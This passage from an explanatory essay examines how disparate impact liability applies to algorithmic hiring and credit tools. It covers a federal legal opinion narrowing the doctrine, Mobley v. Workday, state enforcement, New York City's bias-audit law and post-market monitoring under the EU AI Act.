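*Griggs* is the hardest of the four to fit to this reading, because the Court ruled against Duke Power despite findings that the company had no discriminatory intent. The office answers that there was at least a serious risk of such intent. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect, which makes the result easier to accept on the office's theory. But the Court said that a lack of discriminatory intent does not save such a practice. That is hard to reconcile with a doctrine that exists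 only to find intent.

The causation limit raises a similar problem if courts read it broadly. Duke Power did not create the segregated schools that had left many Black workers without diplomas. If courts disregarded every gap that originated outside the company, the workers in *Griggs* might have lost.

The office's claim about pressure has better support, because Meta did adjust the results of its housing ads to meet a group target. *Discrimination*, a Harvard Law Review article, lists other remedies that Meta could have chosen, such as removing protected traits from the training data or telling users how the system had selected their ads. Meta instead added a second algorithm to rebalance the first one's results. But Meta had agreed to a numerical target, and Title VII doesn't set one. Under Title VII, an employer can keep a justified practice, whatever the ratio between groups' selection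 rates, if nobody can identify an equally good alternative.

### What survives in federal agencies, courts and states

One National Law Review article reports that the opinion binds federal executive agencies generally, while another reports that it binds only the EEOC. Both report that it does not bind courts. As of July 2026, no court had ruled on the three limits, and Congress had not changed Title VII.

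Federal enforcement had largely stopped before the opinion appeared. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. On 30 September 2025, the EEOC stopped investigating complaints based solely on disparate impact, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. The Justice Department said the June opinion helped implement the order. In October 2026, the EEOC also withdrew its 2012 guidance on criminal records, which had warned employers about neutral exclusions that affect one group more than others. National Law Review's *EEOC Pulls Criminal History Guidance; But Employers Must Not Overcorrect* (2026) notes that applicants can still challenge such exclusions in court.

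National Law Review reports that the EEOC expects its withdrawal of the guidelines' interpretive parts to take effect in January 2027. A separate, less conspicuous proposal, at an earlier stage, would end the guidelines' duty to keep data that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. Together with a plan to end annual workforce reports, it could remove the main federal requirement to collect applicants' demographic data. Losing these data would not affect rule checks, but it could do more lasting damage to outcome monitoring than the withdrawal. Even if a later administration revived impact cases, nobody could reliably calculate an impact ratio for years in which employers recorded no group labels.

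Private lawsuits continue, and the best-known one about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. The plaintiff, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and was rejected for all of them, often within hours. Mondaq's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous To Employers* describes the case as of mid-2026. The court had let him sue Workday as an agent of the employers and had provisionally allowed applicants over 40 across the country to join a collective claim. In March 2026, the court rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. The case was still in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence.

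The June opinion does not address age claims, so its limits do not apply to them. *Mobley* has so far settled who can sue whom, but not whether the software discriminates. The plaintiff's own record cannot settle that, because someone with an independent 2% chance at each of 100 jobs would be rejected every time in 13% of cases. To show a disparate impact, his lawyers need figures for the other applicants, which a rejected candidate normally cannot get without a lawsuit. Mondaq's *New Stanford Study Reveals Bias In AI Hiring Tools* contrasts the case with *Harper v. Sirius XM*, in which an applicant sued the employer instead of the software company.

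Several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. In December 2025, New York added disparate impact liability for employment to its Human Rights Law, and New Jersey expanded its rules. Illinois and Maryland have passed bills that codify the doctrine. DCI Consulting notes that some states have formally adopted the federal selection guidelines, so the guidelines can remain in effect there after the EEOC's version ends.

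In September 2026, fourteen attorneys general jointly said they would keep enforcing disparate impact liability. According to National Law Review's *Fourteen States Remind Employers* (2026), their guidance cites recent actions over algorithmic bias in lending and tenant screening, and court decisions that let disparate impact claims about hiring tools proceed. These cases show that the doctrine can apply to automated decisions, but settlements and early rulings provide much less evidence about whether gaps between groups narrowed afterwards.

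An employer can now be challenged under both views of the same data. If the recruiter kept its experience requirement, New York could ask whether the ratio of 0.70 was justified. Adding points to women's scores would risk a disparate treatment claim from rejected men. Replacing the requirement with the skills test would apply one standard to everyone, but the recruiter would still have to explain why it switched.

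### The case for impact liability

Supporters first argue that intent is hard to find in software. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition, argues in *When Machines Discriminate* that most AI systems are not deliberately built to discriminate. Companies also keep their data and model designs secret, and some models are too complex for anyone to interpret. A law that punishes only intentional discrimination would therefore miss much of the harm.

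Large gaps between groups can arise without anyone intending them. Brookings describes a study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial tools that identify gender from photographs. The tools were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for up to 34% of darker-skinned women. The care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is another example.

*Griggs* shows that intent can be hard to prove even when people make the decisions. The trial court did not find that Duke Power meant to discriminate, despite the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its test. A rejected applicant who cannot inspect a software company's model is likely to have much weaker evidence.

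*Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from fourteen state attorneys general, gives impact liability two purposes, which are to expose disguised intent or unconscious prejudice and to remove barriers that are unjustified whatever their origin. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts part of the first purpose, since it would still use impact to detect intentional discrimination. The two sides disagree mostly about the second purpose, and so about whether an employer that means no harm may keep excluding a group when it could do equally well without excluding them.

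Supporters can point to the 1991 Act, which requires the employer to demonstrate business necessity and does not mention proving its motive. The attorneys general add that neither a president nor an agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed.

The coalition argues in *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Conclusion* that impact liability does not create quotas, because the doctrine demands only reasonable changes consistent with an employer's legitimate needs. In the recruiter's case, switching to the skills test would be such a change. It would add 60 women to the list and remove 20 men, but nobody would gain or lose points because of their sex.

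This reply answers the claim that the law requires quotas, but leaves open whether the law encourages them. A cautious employer may want to avoid even a lawsuit it would win, and keeping the ratio above 0.8 is cheaper than proving in court that a requirement predicts good work. The opinion cites legal cases but gives no figures on how often employers do this.

The office treats even neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Yet under its third limit, an employer can still be held liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact. An employer that adopts the alternative to avoid liability has changed its practice because of the group result. The office would still need to explain why that change is lawful when similar ones are not.

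### A proposal to test an algorithm's factors

Robert VerBruggen of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants to narrow impact liability without leaving unintended algorithmic bias unregulated. VerBruggen (2026), in *The Future of Disparate Impact*, proposes that somebody who challenges an algorithm should have to show one of two things:

- the algorithm relies on factors with no reasonable relationship to the job
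- it distorts a job-related factor so that it becomes a proxy for a protected trait

A correlation between a factor and a protected trait would not be enough. VerBruggen's example of distortion is an algorithm that scores degrees from historically Black colleges lower than degrees from equally selective and academically similar colleges. The employer could defend itself with a reasonable explanation, such as weak teaching at the historically Black colleges in a subject the job requires.

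An auditor could look for this by submitting the same CV twice and changing only the college, which would show how the algorithm treats that qualification. If a second bias cancelled out the first in the selection rates, an impact case would have no gap to start from, but the two CVs would still get different scores.

The proposal misses other problems that the three-step test can catch. The recruiter's experience requirement is reasonably related to the job, and the recruiter treats three years of experience the same way for everyone. The requirement would therefore pass under the proposal at a ratio of 0.70, even though an equally accurate skills test was available.

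An algorithm like the care algorithm would be a borderline case. Past medical spending is reasonably related to future medical need, so a similar factor in hiring would satisfy the first part. A challenger could argue under the second part that spending had become a proxy for race. But VerBruggen also wants to shield employers from complaints about "mere technical imperfections in how traits are measured", and a manufacturer could describe the mistake that way. Researchers found the mistake only by using population data, so lawyers may also need such data to know which factor to test.

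To make the test workable, VerBruggen would require algorithms to score specific job-related traits that people can understand, and employers to tell applicants which traits they measured and why. He accepts that this would sacrifice some accuracy and efficiency. He would also give employers some protection from liability if they audit their systems beforehand. But a company can change its model after an audit, so this protection would be safer if it covered only logged decisions that an auditor can match to the audited model.

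### New York City enforces publication

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a bias audit from the past year and to notify candidates, but it sets no minimum impact ratio. According to city guidance cited in National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers do not have to act on the audit's findings. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.30 can therefore comply, but failing to publish can be a breach whatever the ratio.

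The city's inspectors therefore check the employer's paperwork for compliance with the rules. They ask whether an audit exists and is recent enough, and whether the employer posted it and told candidates. The outcome statistic is part of a document the employer has to produce.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

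The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others may have decided that theirs was exempt. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge this themselves. The researchers used the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot distinguish these employers from violators. A larger sample would have had the same problem. Requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses an automated tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, why, would give inspectors something to check.

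In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same number and found 17 possible violations.

These were possible violations, not rulings against the companies, and one company could account for more than one. They do not give a violation rate for the city, but they show that a rule check can fail in practice even when the rule seems simple. If all 17 were real violations, the city had found about one in 17. It should be easier to verify that a company has posted a document than that a candidate's experience is "relevant", yet two public bodies came to very different totals.

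Both reviews measured whether employers did the paperwork, not whether women or minority candidates were more likely to get interviews after the law took effect, so the record cannot show whether publication reduces gaps. Comparing the published ratios over time would not answer that question either, because employers with poor ratios have the strongest reason to decide that their tools are exempt, so those that publish may have better ratios than the rest.

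The state's December 2025 change to its Human Rights Law means an applicant could use a low published ratio to support an impact claim under state law, although the city still does not penalise low ratios. This might encourage employers to fix their tools or make them less willing to publish. National Law Review warns that avoiding an audit is also risky, because an employer can be liable for a tool's impact without having measured it.

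Colorado's 2024 AI law took a broader approach. It would have required organisations that use high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. They would also have had to assess each system's effects and review it every year. In 2025, before any of these duties applied, the legislature postponed them from February to the end of June 2026, so the original timetable produced no evidence on whether annual reviews find or reduce gaps. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law also recognises disparate impact, separately from the AI law.

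### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to monitor a system after launch. It applies to the providers of high-risk systems, usually the companies that develop them. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring for individuals and decisions about access to essential public services. A provider must have a written monitoring plan, and must collect and analyse enough performance data throughout the system's lifetime to show whether it still meets the Act's other requirements.

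Article 72 does not specify a fairness metric or a minimum ratio. The table gives one interpretation of what the provider of a credit-scoring system would have to measure.

| Requirement in the Act | What the provider could measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | How often borrowers repay at each predicted level of risk, by group and over time |
| Suitable data, examined for bias | Whether current applicants still resemble the people in the training data |
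| Automatic logs | The share of decisions with a complete record and model version |
| Human oversight | How often staff override the system, and whether they can do so in time |
| Management of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Complaints, unexplained gaps between groups and harms that testing did not predict |

The first row can cover only approved borrowers. The provider also depends on its customers for most of the data. A software company that sells to 50 lenders may not know which borrowers repaid or which groups the borrowers belonged to. The Act lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, but only under strict conditions.

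The duty combines both kinds of check. Logs let an auditor examine single decisions, and performance data can reveal problems across the population. But the provider monitors whether its system continues to meet legal requirements, which is a narrower question than whether borrowers end up better off. A provider could satisfy a reasonable reading of Article 72 without measuring over-indebtedness or comparing its system with a counterfactual baseline.

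There is no enforcement record yet for high-risk uses in areas such as hiring and credit. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, a provider does not have to meet the requirements that its monitoring is supposed to test. Most systems on the market by that date will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. If a lender starts using a newly covered system in December 2027 and follows its first applicants for five years, it will have their results in December 2032.
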